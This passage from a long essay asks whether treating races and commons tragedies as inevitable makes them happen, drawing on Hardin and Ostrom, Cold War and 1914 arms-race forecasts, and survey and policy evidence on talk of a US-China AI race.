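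The best predictor of whether people played safe was what their rival had just done. When the two were level and a participant had played safe in the previous round, the odds of switching to unsafe play were nearly twice as high if the rival had played unsafe. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

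This result looks like conditional cooperation, but it comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect. Because every participant was in a race, the experiment also can't show how calling something a race affects people who might not have seen it as one.

A survey experiment from 2019 came closer to testing the message. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all the American respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, along with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking.

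Most of the messages had little effect, but the warning of war with the Musk quotation cut agreement with investing more in military AI by 27%. The same warning with Hawking's appeal to common humanity had no clear effect, so the result may depend on the wording. The respondents also didn't see the two policies as opposites. Of those who wanted to cooperate with China, 29% also wanted to spend more on military AI. Even the comparison group had read about an arms race, so we can't tell from this experiment whether hearing about one reduces support for cooperation.

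More recent attempts are tiny. In a pilot described in the online post *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people estimated the chances of several kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being the US president and hearing that China had made an AI breakthrough. They put the chance of a robust mutual pause at 19%, against 13% for the others. The self-fulfilment claim would suggest the opposite, but a few unusual answers could produce such a gap in a group this small. *Mikko's Shortform* reports two studies with 79 people in all, one of them using a similar crisis. Neither exercise significantly changed attitudes to cooperation, but support was already very high and had little room to rise.

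Larger surveys measure people's opinions, but not how talk of an AI race affects them. In an April 2026 survey reported in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, so mentioning the rivalry clearly doesn't make everyone support racing. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The two leading powers might differ from the rest because of talk of a race, or because they have the most to give up.

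No published experiment appears to compare people told that the AI race is inescapable with similar people told that it is hard to stop. Such an experiment would not be difficult to run. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans different messages about AI's effect on the environment, and the favourable one reduced support for regulating AI. A similar study of messages about the AI race should also ask people what they expect China to do and how much they think winning is worth. Otherwise, a drop in support for a treaty could mean either that people had lost hope of stopping the race or that they had decided to try to win it.

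## What followed when the tragedy of the commons was treated as inevitable?

For decades, officials and scholars used one Moloch-style argument to guide policy on pastures, forests and fisheries. The biologist Garrett Hardin made the argument in "The Tragedy of the Commons", published in *Science* in 1968. Many readers concluded that people who share a resource will destroy it unless someone else controls it. But some people were already managing shared resources well, and they lost the power to do so when governments took over.

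### The herdsman's sum

Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one more animal keeps the whole gain but shares the damage with everyone else who uses the pasture.

Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture, and an extra cow is worth $100 to its owner but costs the ten of them a total of $300 in lost grazing. The owner's share of the damage is $30, so he gains $70 by adding the cow, while the group loses $200. He would keep adding cows until each one did $1,000 of damage, although the group starts to lose once the damage per cow passes $100. With a hundred herdsmen, he would keep going until each cow did $10,000 of damage. As on Alexander's lake, the owner gains by adding the cow whatever his neighbours do.

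The economist William Forster Lloyd had made much the same argument in the 1830s, and H. Scott Gordon had applied it to fisheries in 1954. Hardin put it more dramatically, calling the process remorseless and writing that "ruin is the destination toward which all men rush".

Hardin used the pasture mainly as a metaphor for overpopulation. He thought parents gain from having children while everyone shares the cost of feeding them, and that appeals to conscience would fail. He wanted society to end people's freedom to have as many children as they like. For pastures and other resources, he recommended private property or legal coercion.

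Hardin was therefore not strictly a fatalist, since he predicted ruin unless someone introduced ownership or coercion. In 1968 he described the coercion he wanted as mutual and agreed to by most of the people affected, which could cover a village that makes its own grazing rules. But he later wrote as if the only choices were private enterprise and socialism, to be introduced with "whatever force may be required to make the change stick". He was fatalistic about herdsmen solving the problem themselves, but much more hopeful about solutions imposed by others.

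### Ostrom's reply

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, accepted that the herdsman's calculation describes some real situations, but she objected to how people used it. A theorist holds certain constraints fixed in order to analyse a model, and readers then assume that they are fixed in the world unless an outside authority changes them. Herders who meet every day can often change the rules, unlike the suspects in the original prisoner's dilemma, who can't because the district attorney has them in jail. Yet, as Ostrom points out in *Reformulating the Commons*, the standard theory of fisheries assumes that anyone may fish and that the fishers never talk to one another or try to limit access.

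Policy writers left the users out and divided into two camps. The political theorist William Ophuls wrote in 1973 of "the tragic necessity of Leviathan", meaning a government with strong powers of coercion. In 1981 Robert J. Smith called private property "the only way" to avoid the tragedy, and Ostrom observes that he and Ophuls cannot both be right.

She uses a game to show what can go wrong with the first remedy. Two herders each make a profit of 10 if both keep to their share of what the pasture can support, and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he makes 11 and the other loses 1. So each herder earns 1 more by overgrazing, whatever the other does. An official who fines every overgrazer 2 would remove the temptation.

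Suppose, however, that the official catches only 70% of overgrazers and wrongly fines 30% of the careful herders. The average fine is 1.4 for overgrazing and 0.6 for restraint. This difference of 0.8 is less than the 1 a herder gains by overgrazing, so both herders overgraze and each loses 1.4 on average. They would have been better off with no official. The fine works only if the official judges correctly more than 75% of the time. A herder who sees the neighbour's cattle every day might find that easier than an inspector from the capital would.

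Dividing the pasture is risky where rain is unreliable. One half may be lush this year and bare the next, so each owner sometimes has more grass than the animals can eat and sometimes too little to keep them alive. Sharing the whole pasture spreads the risk. Ostrom therefore adds another option, in which the herders write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. In her game, this leaves them better off than overgrazing as long as enforcement costs each herder less than 10.

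She argued that economists and policy analysts had scarcely considered this approach, not that it would always work. Herders can misjudge how many animals the land will support, and their monitoring can break down.

### How the fishers of Alanya shared the sea

About 100 fishers worked the coastal waters of Alanya, Turkey, mostly from boats with crews of two or three. In the early 1970s they were fighting over the best fishing spots, sometimes violently, and the competition was raising their costs. Ostrom retells the biologist Fikret Berkes's account of how they solved the problem.

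Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade experimenting. They named and listed every usable fishing spot, and spaced the spots so that nets at one would not block fish from reaching the next. Every September, all licensed fishers, whether or not they belong to the cooperative, draw lots for a starting spot. Each boat then moves one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day from January to May. The fish migrate along the coast, so the change of direction gives every boat a similar chance at them.

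The fishers hardly need inspectors. Anyone who leaves a poor spot for a good one will almost certainly find the boat whose turn it is already there, with a crew ready to defend its place. The other fishers will take that crew's side because they will want the same protection when their own turn comes. They have easily settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

This is neither private ownership nor central control. Nobody owns a spot, and a government department could hardly have mapped the spots without sending someone to fish there for years. But the state did help through national law, which gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements, and the fishers deposit the agreed list with the mayor and the police every year.

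Ostrom also compared arrangements that had lasted for generations, including Swiss mountain meadows, Japanese village forests and Spanish irrigation channels. She identified eight features, called design principles. Clear boundaries show who may use the resource and where it ends. The rules fit local conditions, and the people they affect can help change them. Someone monitors what users do, penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, and there is a cheap way to settle disputes. The government at least allows the users to organise. Where the resource is large, small groups work within bigger ones.

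Her book also includes failures, among them two other Turkish fisheries. Users may have no way to build trust, or powerful people may profit from the present arrangement and block change. An outside authority may forbid new rules, or conditions may change too fast for users to adapt. So she replaced the claim that users are trapped with the claim that only some are, which lets officials investigate whether a particular group is trapped and why.

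### Talking and fining in the laboratory

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether people could restrain themselves without an outside enforcer. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) describes these experiments and their results.

Eight players divided their tokens between two markets in each round. A token in the safe market always paid 5 cents. A token in the shared market paid 23 cents, minus a quarter of a cent for every token the whole group had put there. The group earns the most with 36 tokens in the shared market, where each pays 14 cents. But like the herdsman, a player with an average share still gains by adding one more. The extra token earns that player about 12.6 cents, instead of 5 cents in the safe market, while the other seven lose about 7.9 cents between them. Players who cared only about their own earnings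 would keep adding tokens until there were 64 in the shared market, each paying 7 cents.

Group earnings were measured on a scale from 0%, which is what the safe market alone pays, to 100%, the most the group can earn. Selfish play was predicted to give about 40%, and groups whose members had 10 tokens each and could not talk reached 37%. When they could talk face to face before each round, they reached almost 100%. Players still chose in private and nobody could enforce a promise, yet they broke their agreements on only 19 of 368 occasions.

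With 25 tokens each, players could do more damage, and the results varied more:

| What the players could do | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Choose in silence | −3% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 39% |
| Talk before each round | 62% |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% |
| Choose their own fines and a joint plan | 93% |

These figures leave out the cost of the fines, which players had to pay a fee to impose. When players could fine each other but not talk, that cost wiped out the gain from fining. It also reduced the 85% figure to 69%. Some players who had been fined retaliated against those they suspected of fining them, often players who had shown restraint.

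Standard theory predicted that neither talk nor fines would help, because in a game with a known end, a selfish player would break any promise and never pay to punish someone else. Many players were evidently not selfish in that way, as in the experiments on conditional cooperation.

The 93% is less impressive than it looks because it comes only from the four groups, out of six, that agreed on fines and a plan. The two that did not agree reached only 56%, and their members defected 42% of the time. The agreements may have made people cooperate, or the more cooperative groups may have been the ones that could agree. All the players had taken part in earlier rounds of the experiment, so they knew what overuse would cost them.

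The evidence that talking helps is stronger. According to Janssen, Lee and Tyson, experimenters have replicated the effects of communication and costly punishment in various laboratory settings. But *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* found that talking raised yields, while letting players punish one another did not, whether or not they could also talk. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports a similar ranking from a computer game in which players moved characters around a screen to collect tokens. A policymaker who assumes that talk is useless in a commons will therefore tend to overlook what may be the cheapest remedy.

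### Nepal's forests

Nepal nationalised its private forests in 1957, and many other developing countries took over land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Ostrom, local rules about who could cut wood, and how much, tended to lose their legal force after these takeovers. The national governments usually had too little money and too few staff to enforce rules of their own, so in practice anyone could use what the state legally owned. Villagers also had less reason to spare a tree, because they could no longer count on benefiting from it later.

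Ostrom recounts that foresters in some of these countries earned so little that they commonly took bribes. She names Nepal, Thailand, Niger and India as countries where researchers had documented the damage.

Advocates of nationalisation had argued that villagers could not look after forests. Where villagers had been doing so, nationalisation helped make the claim true by abolishing the rules that had protected the forests. This was a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, although the people who believed it were officials rather than rivals.

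But Hardin can't have caused this, because Nepal passed its law eleven years before his article appeared. The Rana family had ruled until 1951, and its members and allies held large areas of forest as private grants. Breaking up those holdings was an obvious aim for the new government, which also wanted the revenue from timber. Officials had also long been contemptuous of villagers' ability to manage forests. At most, Hardin's article later gave such policies a scientific justification.

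Nepal gradually changed course, starting with rules in 1978 that let village councils take over some forest land. A 1993 law let groups of local users manage forests under plans approved by the forestry department, though the state still owns the land. Thousands of groups now do so, and tree cover in the hills has generally recovered. The new rules are only part of the reason, since many young people have also left the hills to work abroad, leaving fewer to cut wood or plough steep slopes.

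Wai Fung Lam compared over 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, in a study cited by Ostrom, and found that farmers' own channels, built from mud, rocks and sticks, produced better harvests than government systems with modern concrete and iron headworks. This wasn't an experiment, and farmers may have chosen easier sites. But the result is hard to reconcile with the belief that local users need a national agency to organise them.

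### Fencing the range

In his Econlib entry, Hardin supports private pasture with a 1974 satellite image of North Africa. It showed a dark patch of 390 square miles, which turned out to be a fenced ranch full of grass. The owners rotated their animals among five sections, resting each for four years. Outside the fence, where nomads grazed their herds, drought and overgrazing had devastated the land.

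The comparison shows that resting a pasture helps, but not that only owners can rest one. The fence also forced herds that might have grazed those 390 square miles to go elsewhere, which in a drought meant more animals on the remaining grass.

Botswana's Tribal Grazing Land Policy of 1975 put similar reasoning into practice. The government argued that nobody grazing communal land had a reason to keep a smaller herd, because if one owner removed cattle, another would add more. It offered owners of large herds exclusive leases on big ranches. These owners were supposed to leave the communal land so that poorer herders would have more room.

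The plan depended on finding empty land for the ranches, but people already lived on and used much of the land. Many ranchers also kept their right to graze the communal land. They could use up the grass behind their fences and then send their cattle back to the commons, so the policy did little to change the herdsman's calculation for the owners of the largest herds. The ranches were often no better managed than the land around them.

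Hardin's logic is much easier to find in this policy than in Nepal's law, although others had made the same argument and colonial officials had long complained about communal grazing. Beef was an important export, and wealthy, powerful cattle owners had for years been taking control of grazing land by drilling private boreholes. They stood to gain from exclusive leases whether or not communal grazing was destroying the range. The argument that herders would overgraze shared land was part of the government's public case, but the policy might have gone ahead without it.

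The clearest evidence of Hardin's influence is in policy advice rather than laws. Ostrom quotes several scholars and officials who said, often citing the tragedy of the commons, that shared resources needed public control or private owners. It is much harder to establish how many governments would have acted differently without that advice.

### Where the pessimists were right

The cod off Newfoundland seemed inexhaustible for centuries. By 1968, the year of Hardin's article, fleets from many countries were catching more than 800,000 tonnes of northern cod a year. Hardin's description fits this period well, because most of the fishing grounds lay in international waters, where no village or country could keep the others out.

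In 1977 Canada extended its control to 200 miles from shore. Three years later its fisheries minister, Roméo LeBlanc, warned in a speech that unrestrained self-interest would lead more and more boats to chase fewer and fewer fish. Ostrom quoted the speech and objected, correctly, that he made it sound as if all Canadian fisheries worked that way, when some had effective rules of their own. But the cod did collapse, and Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work.

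The collapse is awkward for both sides. LeBlanc's fear came true under central control, one of the standard remedies. Government scientists badly overestimated how many cod were left, and ministers based quotas on those estimates while inshore fishers complained that their catches were shrinking. But the fishers could not have saved the cod alone, since a village agreement cannot stop a trawler offshore. Ostrom herself wanted larger authorities to work alongside local ones, partly to gather scientific knowledge and regulate resources that extend beyond any one community.

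In the Econlib entry, Hardin explains failures of this kind by arguing that the 200-mile limits merely shrank the commons to the size of a nation. When a government limits only the total catch or the number of fishing days, each owner still has a reason to catch as much as possible before the others do, so owners buy bigger and faster boats than anyone needs.

Catch shares are meant to stop this race. A regulator sets the total catch for the year and gives each fisher a fixed share of it, often with the right to sell that share. A fisher entitled to 1% of the catch gains nothing by getting to the fish first, and benefits if the stock grows, because 1% of a bigger catch is worth more.

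Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, examined records from more than 11,000 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. Those with catch shares were half as likely to have collapsed by 2003, according to Pacific Standard's *Teach a Man to Share a Fish, and He'll Fish Forever*, and the longer a fishery had used them, the better its condition.

This is the best evidence that the pessimists were right about fishing without individual limits, but only about 1% of the fisheries used catch shares (KUCB, *Catch shares might save fisheries*, 2008), so the result depends on little more than a hundred of them. Governments may also have introduced catch shares where fish were easier to manage. In *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability*, Costello, Lynham and colleagues (2010) used methods designed to separate a policy's effect from such differences,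 and again found that catch shares prevent collapse. They acknowledged that later studies had both supported and challenged the finding.

The result also does not settle the argument between Hardin and Ostrom, because it compared catch shares with conventional regulation, not with arrangements like Alanya's. Catch shares still depend on a public authority to set the total catch and punish cheats, and the fish in the sea still belong to nobody in particular. If the regulator overestimates the stock, as Canada's did, dividing the quota into shares will not prevent overfishing.

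### The missing word

Hardin eventually conceded the main point. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Uncommon Tragedy*, he did so in a 1988 reply in *New Scientist*, where he said that his title should have been "The tragedy of the unmanaged commons". In a later essay reproduced by The Garrett Hardin Society, he wrote that, to judge from his critics, leaving out "unmanaged" had been his "weightiest mistake".

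Hardin kept much of his original argument. In his Econlib entry, he still says that an unmanaged commons "inevitably ends in ruin" once goods are scarce, and he doubts that large groups can manage themselves. He says that among the Hutterites, a religious community who hold their property in common, shame keeps people working only while a colony has fewer than about 150 members. But a larger colony could still adopt penalties, and some of the groups Ostrom studied had as many as 15,000 people.

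Even so, the extra word makes a great difference to policy. The original article seemed to predict what would happen to any shared pasture, but the corrected version applies only if nobody is managing it, so an official has to find out whether anyone is. In Alanya, that would have meant visiting the coffeehouse. An analyst who saw only a hundred boats and no government inspectors could easily have mistaken a managed fishery for an unmanaged one.

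Officials may lose a fishery if they wrongly assume that its users are managing it well, as the world nearly lost the northern cod when anyone could fish for it. They may also destroy rules that took generations to develop because they wrongly think users are helpless. In Nepal, the state took more than twenty years even to begin handing forests back. The herdsman's calculation is a good reason to check who can use a resource and what happens to people who take too much, but the answers can't be deduced from it.

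The episode gives only limited support to the fatalism objection as critics usually state it. Belief in the tragedy encouraged governments to act, sometimes too confidently, rather than give up, and it discouraged them from trusting the people who used the commons. The episode gives somewhat more support to the claim that the argument serves as an excuse, since it gave cattle owners and state agencies a respectable reason to take control of land they wanted for other reasons.

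The more hopeful cases are only a partial guide to AI. Ostrom chose to study small resources within a single country. Their users could seriously harm each other but not outsiders, and most could also turn to courts or local officials. Rival states building superintelligence would lack that support, and their failure could harm everyone else. In that respect they resemble the fleets that fished for cod in 1968 more than the boats at Alanya.

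## Did predictions of earlier arms races feed them or help to prevent them?

Governments have been acting on forecasts of war and arms races for more than a century, so we can compare some of those forecasts with what followed. Houghton (2009), in *The Role of Self-Fulfilling and Self-Negating Prophecies in International Relations*, complained that scholars often say theories of world politics can change the world they describe, but seldom test this against events. Houghton thought two theories tend to fulfil themselves: that democracies don't fight each other, and that trade keeps the peace. The prediction of a "clash of civilizations" was negating itself when Houghton wrote, but might still come true if enough leaders believed in it.

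### Better now than later

In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, told the Kaiser that he thought war was unavoidable, and the sooner it came the better. By 1914 Russia had a rearmament programme due to finish in 1917, and Moltke doubted that Germany could win after that.

Suppose German planners think they have a 60% chance of winning a war in 1914 and a 40% chance in 1917. Victory is worth 1 to them, defeat 0 and lasting peace 0.8, so they prefer peace to either war. Let *q* be the probability they assign to war in 1917 if they wait. Waiting is worth 0.4*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*), or 0.8 − 0.4*q*, and war in 1914 is worth 0.6, so they should attack in 1914 if *q* is above one half. Someone who convinces them that war is certain can therefore lead them to start one, even though nothing about Russia has changed.

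At the end of July 1914, Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, used similar reasoning to persuade the Tsar that war had become inevitable and that preparing for it was safer than holding back for fear of provoking it. The Tsar ordered general mobilisation the same day. German plans relied on beating France before Russia was ready, so Germany sent Russia an ultimatum and declared war on 1 August.

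However, the reasoning that led Germany to favour fighting early should have led Russia to delay, because Russia's chances were improving as Germany's got worse. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asked why all the continental great powers nevertheless saw 1914 as a good moment for war, and argued that this paradox shows the limits of explaining wars as rational bargaining. According to SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I* (2014), he answered that worries about allies and conditions at home shaped each power's calculations. A government that doubts it will still have its ally's support in three years has a reason to fight now, even if its own army is growing. Snyder and Levy (2015), in *Correspondence*, later debated whether all the powers really saw 1914 as the best year for war.

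Other scholars give fatalism a smaller part. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera emphasised the "cult of the offensive", a widespread belief that whoever attacked first would win. Moltke agreed that the offensive is the best defence. Generals who believe this will rush to mobilise in any serious crisis, even one that nobody had thought inevitable a month earlier. If Germany simply wanted a war, as people in the Allied countries believed within weeks of its outbreak, talk of inevitability looks more like an excuse than a cause. Williamson, Levy and Vasquez (2014), in *July 1914 revisited and revised*, say that the belief in full German responsibility is eroding.

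It is also unclear how many people expected war. In a book reviewed by StrategyPage, the historian Michael Neiberg argues that most Europeans thought war unlikely. The reviewer finds this the weakest part of the book, since the governments that praised peace were also building up their armies. Even if Neiberg is right, fatalism could have mattered, because only a few dozen people made the decisions in July. Contributors to H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, point out that after a century, scholars with no stake in the matter still can't agree on what went wrong.

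Moltke's belief was not enough to cause a war, since he already held it in 1912 and Germany did not fight until 1914. It probably made him and others who shared it more willing to accept war once a crisis came.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched Sputnik, the first satellite, less than two months later. American officials began to forecast a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The estimates for 1961 varied a great deal:

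| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, in 1960 | about 200 |
| US Army and Navy, in 1960 | about 50 |
| US Air Force, in September 1961 | about 50 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number | 4 |

The 1960 figures come from Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history, and the September 1961 figures from the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). Bird and Bird observe that the Air Force exaggerated the most and was also the service most likely to gain from a larger threat, since it would get the new missiles. WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* records that McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, thought the Air Force had been wrong in good faith. The Air Force could have been both self-interested and sincere, because people with very little evidence may sincerely believe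 guesses that suit their interests.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he boasted that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali explains that Khrushchev was bluffing because he knew he was behind and feared that the Americans would take advantage. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to spend less on the military and more on consumer goods, although some American analysts assumed that the Soviets hated the United States and would work day and night to build as many missiles as they could.

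John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the common story that Kennedy was not told the facts until he took office. Early in 1961, Kennedy sped up production of two new missiles, the land-based Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris. By the middle of the year, American forces had 42 ICBMs, ten times as many as the Soviets. By September, spy satellites had shown how few the Soviets had.

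The build-up continued anyway. That September, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The Air Force wanted 2,600. McNamara's draft still put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers, but he also gave reasons that did not depend on a missile gap. He wanted to be able to destroy Soviet bases after a Soviet attack, protect America's allies and insure against a sudden Soviet expansion.

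General Maxwell Taylor reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that most of those who had reviewed the plan thought it exceeded any purely military need, especially given the new intelligence. He also raised the possibility that it would provoke the Soviets into a build-up they might not otherwise undertake. But a smaller plan would have to overcome an apparently widespread belief among Americans that security required ever more missiles. The false alarm had presumably helped create that belief, and correcting the estimate did not remove it.

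Two years later, *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* called the need for more than 950 Minutemen "questionable". The United States built 1,000, along with 656 launchers on Polaris submarines, according to McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). In the speech, he said that planners had to assume a "worst plausible case". If both sides follow this rule, each will treat whatever the other might build as a reason to build more. McNamara himself warned of a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", in which a large American missile defence would push the Soviets to add missiles, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967).

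The Soviet Union eventually built more ICBMs than the United States, so the forecast may have helped to cause what it predicted, only later. On the JFK Library panel, the journalist Fred Kaplan said the American build-up may have spurred the Soviets on, but added that others think the Soviets would have done the same anyway. Some evidence supports that second view. In September 1961, American analysts already expected the Soviets to have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, because the Soviets were developing a better missile. A later estimate published by the Office of the Historian put the number at 105 to 120 in October 1963. The Soviets had probably planned much of this early growth before they knew how large the American force would be. This does not explain why they built so many more later in the decade.

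Correcting the forecast also carried risks. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary said in a speech that the United States was ahead. Naftali believes that publicly exposing Khrushchev's bluff led him to put pressure on the Americans around the world, which ended in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Kennedy had a private channel to Khrushchev, but nobody in his administration seems to have suggested using it instead.

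### Kennedy's warning about fifteen or twenty-five nuclear powers

At a press conference in March 1963, Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. He meant success in negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests. The Soviets had accepted inspections in principle, but the two sides disagreed over whether there should be three a year or seven.

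This was a conditional forecast with dates, numbers and a remedy. Five months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones and required no inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors check their nuclear materials. By the end of 1975 there were about seven nuclear powers, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having nuclear weapons. There are nine today. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts five new nuclear states in the four decades after 1964, including South Africa, which later disarmed.

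The forecast may have prompted the efforts that kept it from coming true, or it may just have been wrong. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller says that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards nuclear weapons after China tested a bomb in 1964. Only India built them. Miller argues that this was largely because the Americans expected such a chain reaction and worked to stop it.

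After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States made sanctions automatic. Miller (2015), in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, argues that the threat deterred states that depended on America. The sanctions the United States imposed have usually failed, because the governments most afraid of them had already given up pursuing nuclear weapons. Judged only by those sanctions, the policy would look useless. Warnings can be misjudged in the same way, because a warning that helps prevent what it predicts will look like a false alarm.

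On the other hand, the Center for Arms Control notes that no chain reaction followed Israel's bomb, although rivals surround the country. If states seldom arm just because a neighbour has, Kennedy exaggerated the danger. Other reasons for restraint included the cost of nuclear weapons and, for Japan and Australia, existing American promises of protection.

Kennedy's remedy, a test ban, was also not the one that Miller credits. France and China refused to sign the treaty, and India signed it but tested underground, which it allowed. American pressure on particular governments seems to have mattered more. Kennedy's warning is still the best candidate here for a self-defeating prophecy, because Miller identifies states that had started towards the bomb and stopped, and says who stopped them. But this doesn't show that the Americans would have pressed less hard if nobody had predicted 25 nuclear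 powers, since China's test might have alarmed them enough.

The Center for Arms Control also says such a forecast could do harm, because telling Middle Eastern governments that an Iranian bomb would make the spread of nuclear weapons unavoidable might give them an excuse to build their own.

### A ban that nobody could check

In the 1960s, scientists warned that if the great powers kept showing how to make biological weapons, many countries would be able to afford to make them. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. So Cold War rivals were able to agree to give up a whole class of weapons.

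But the convention had no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years of signing, the Soviets were expanding a secret programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The West learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted that it existed in 1992.

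Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were also secretly continuing their biological weapons program. If Soviet leaders believed this too, they were racing against a rival that had dropped out, and inspections might have reassured them. But they may instead have found the story useful because they wanted a secret advantage or were unwilling to close laboratories with powerful supporters. We can't tell which from the scientists' testimony, because they heard the story from their superiors.

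The Soviet belief did not become self-fulfilling, because the Americans did not restart their own programme even when they suspected cheating. They had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and saw little military use for biological ones, so it was in their interest to hold back whatever the Soviets did. That limited the damage done by misplaced trust. Rivals who thought a secret programme could give one of them a decisive advantage, as some people think superintelligence would, could not safely rely on a treaty like this one.

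### Did it help to name a remedy?

A warning that includes a remedy can still start an arms race if the remedy frightens the other side. Kennedy named a remedy, a way to verify it and something governments could do, and the outcome was much better than he feared. But Moltke also named a remedy, which was to fight soon, and those who warned of a missile gap proposed building more missiles. Governments could act on either remedy immediately, without anyone else's agreement. Kennedy's remedy, by contrast, would have restrained his own country as well as its rivals.

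The evidence about checking what a rival has built is better, though also mixed. Satellites showed that the feared missile gap did not exist within about a year of their first successful flight, whereas Soviet cheating on biological weapons went unproven for more than a decade. But the satellites did not stop the American missile build-up, because by then it had other justifications and the public expected it. They were more useful once both governments wanted limits. In 1972 the two sides agreed to cap their missiles, and each relied on its own satellites to watch the other.

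Four cases are too few to show which of these features mattered. A warning can have or lack each of the three (a shared remedy, a means of checking, and someone able to act on it), which makes eight possible combinations. The cases also differ in other ways, such as how many countries had to cooperate and how useful the weapons were. All four are famous, and their outcomes are already known. A fairer test would collect forecasts of arms races as people made them, and classify them before looking up what happened.

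Comparing countries that received the same warning avoids some of these problems. India and Taiwan both faced a newly nuclear China, and American officials worried that either might build a bomb. Taiwan stopped its weapons programme because it relied on the United States for its defence. India did not rely on the United States in the same way, and it tested a bomb in 1974. The difference suggests that American leverage mattered more than Kennedy's warnings.

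## Has talk of an unavoidable race with China changed government policy?

American officials have cited a race with China in support of chip controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Most of these policies had other causes, so it is hard to tell how much the talk of a race mattered. In the best-documented case, President Trump called off an order on AI testing, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a nearly identical order 12 days later.

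In 2018 Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race, like an actual race, might make conflict more likely or lead developers to cut corners on safety. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious national goals. But if the talk and the race have the same effects, we can't tell from a loss of caution which of them caused it.

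By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had reached a harsher conclusion. In his paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says that there is a race to AGI, but mostly between American companies.

The word "fiction" applies to only part of what people say about a race with China. They may mean that China is a strong rival in AI, that it is trying to build superintelligence first, or that it will keep trying whatever the United States does. Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the story about superintelligence, not China's strength in AI. Only the third is a claim that the race is inevitable. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, advocates of racing commonly make this claim and conclude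 that diplomacy is not worth trying.

### Counting the headlines

In *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) measured how common race talk was in the press. They searched more than seven million news articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of describing AI: as a competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and the end of human work. In 2020, competition appeared about as often as the other three combined. Newspapers for general readers had converged on it, while specialist foreign policy outlets had become more varied.

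However, more than 95% of the articles, many of them ordinary financial reporting, used none of the four descriptions. Competition was therefore the most common theme within a very small part of the coverage.

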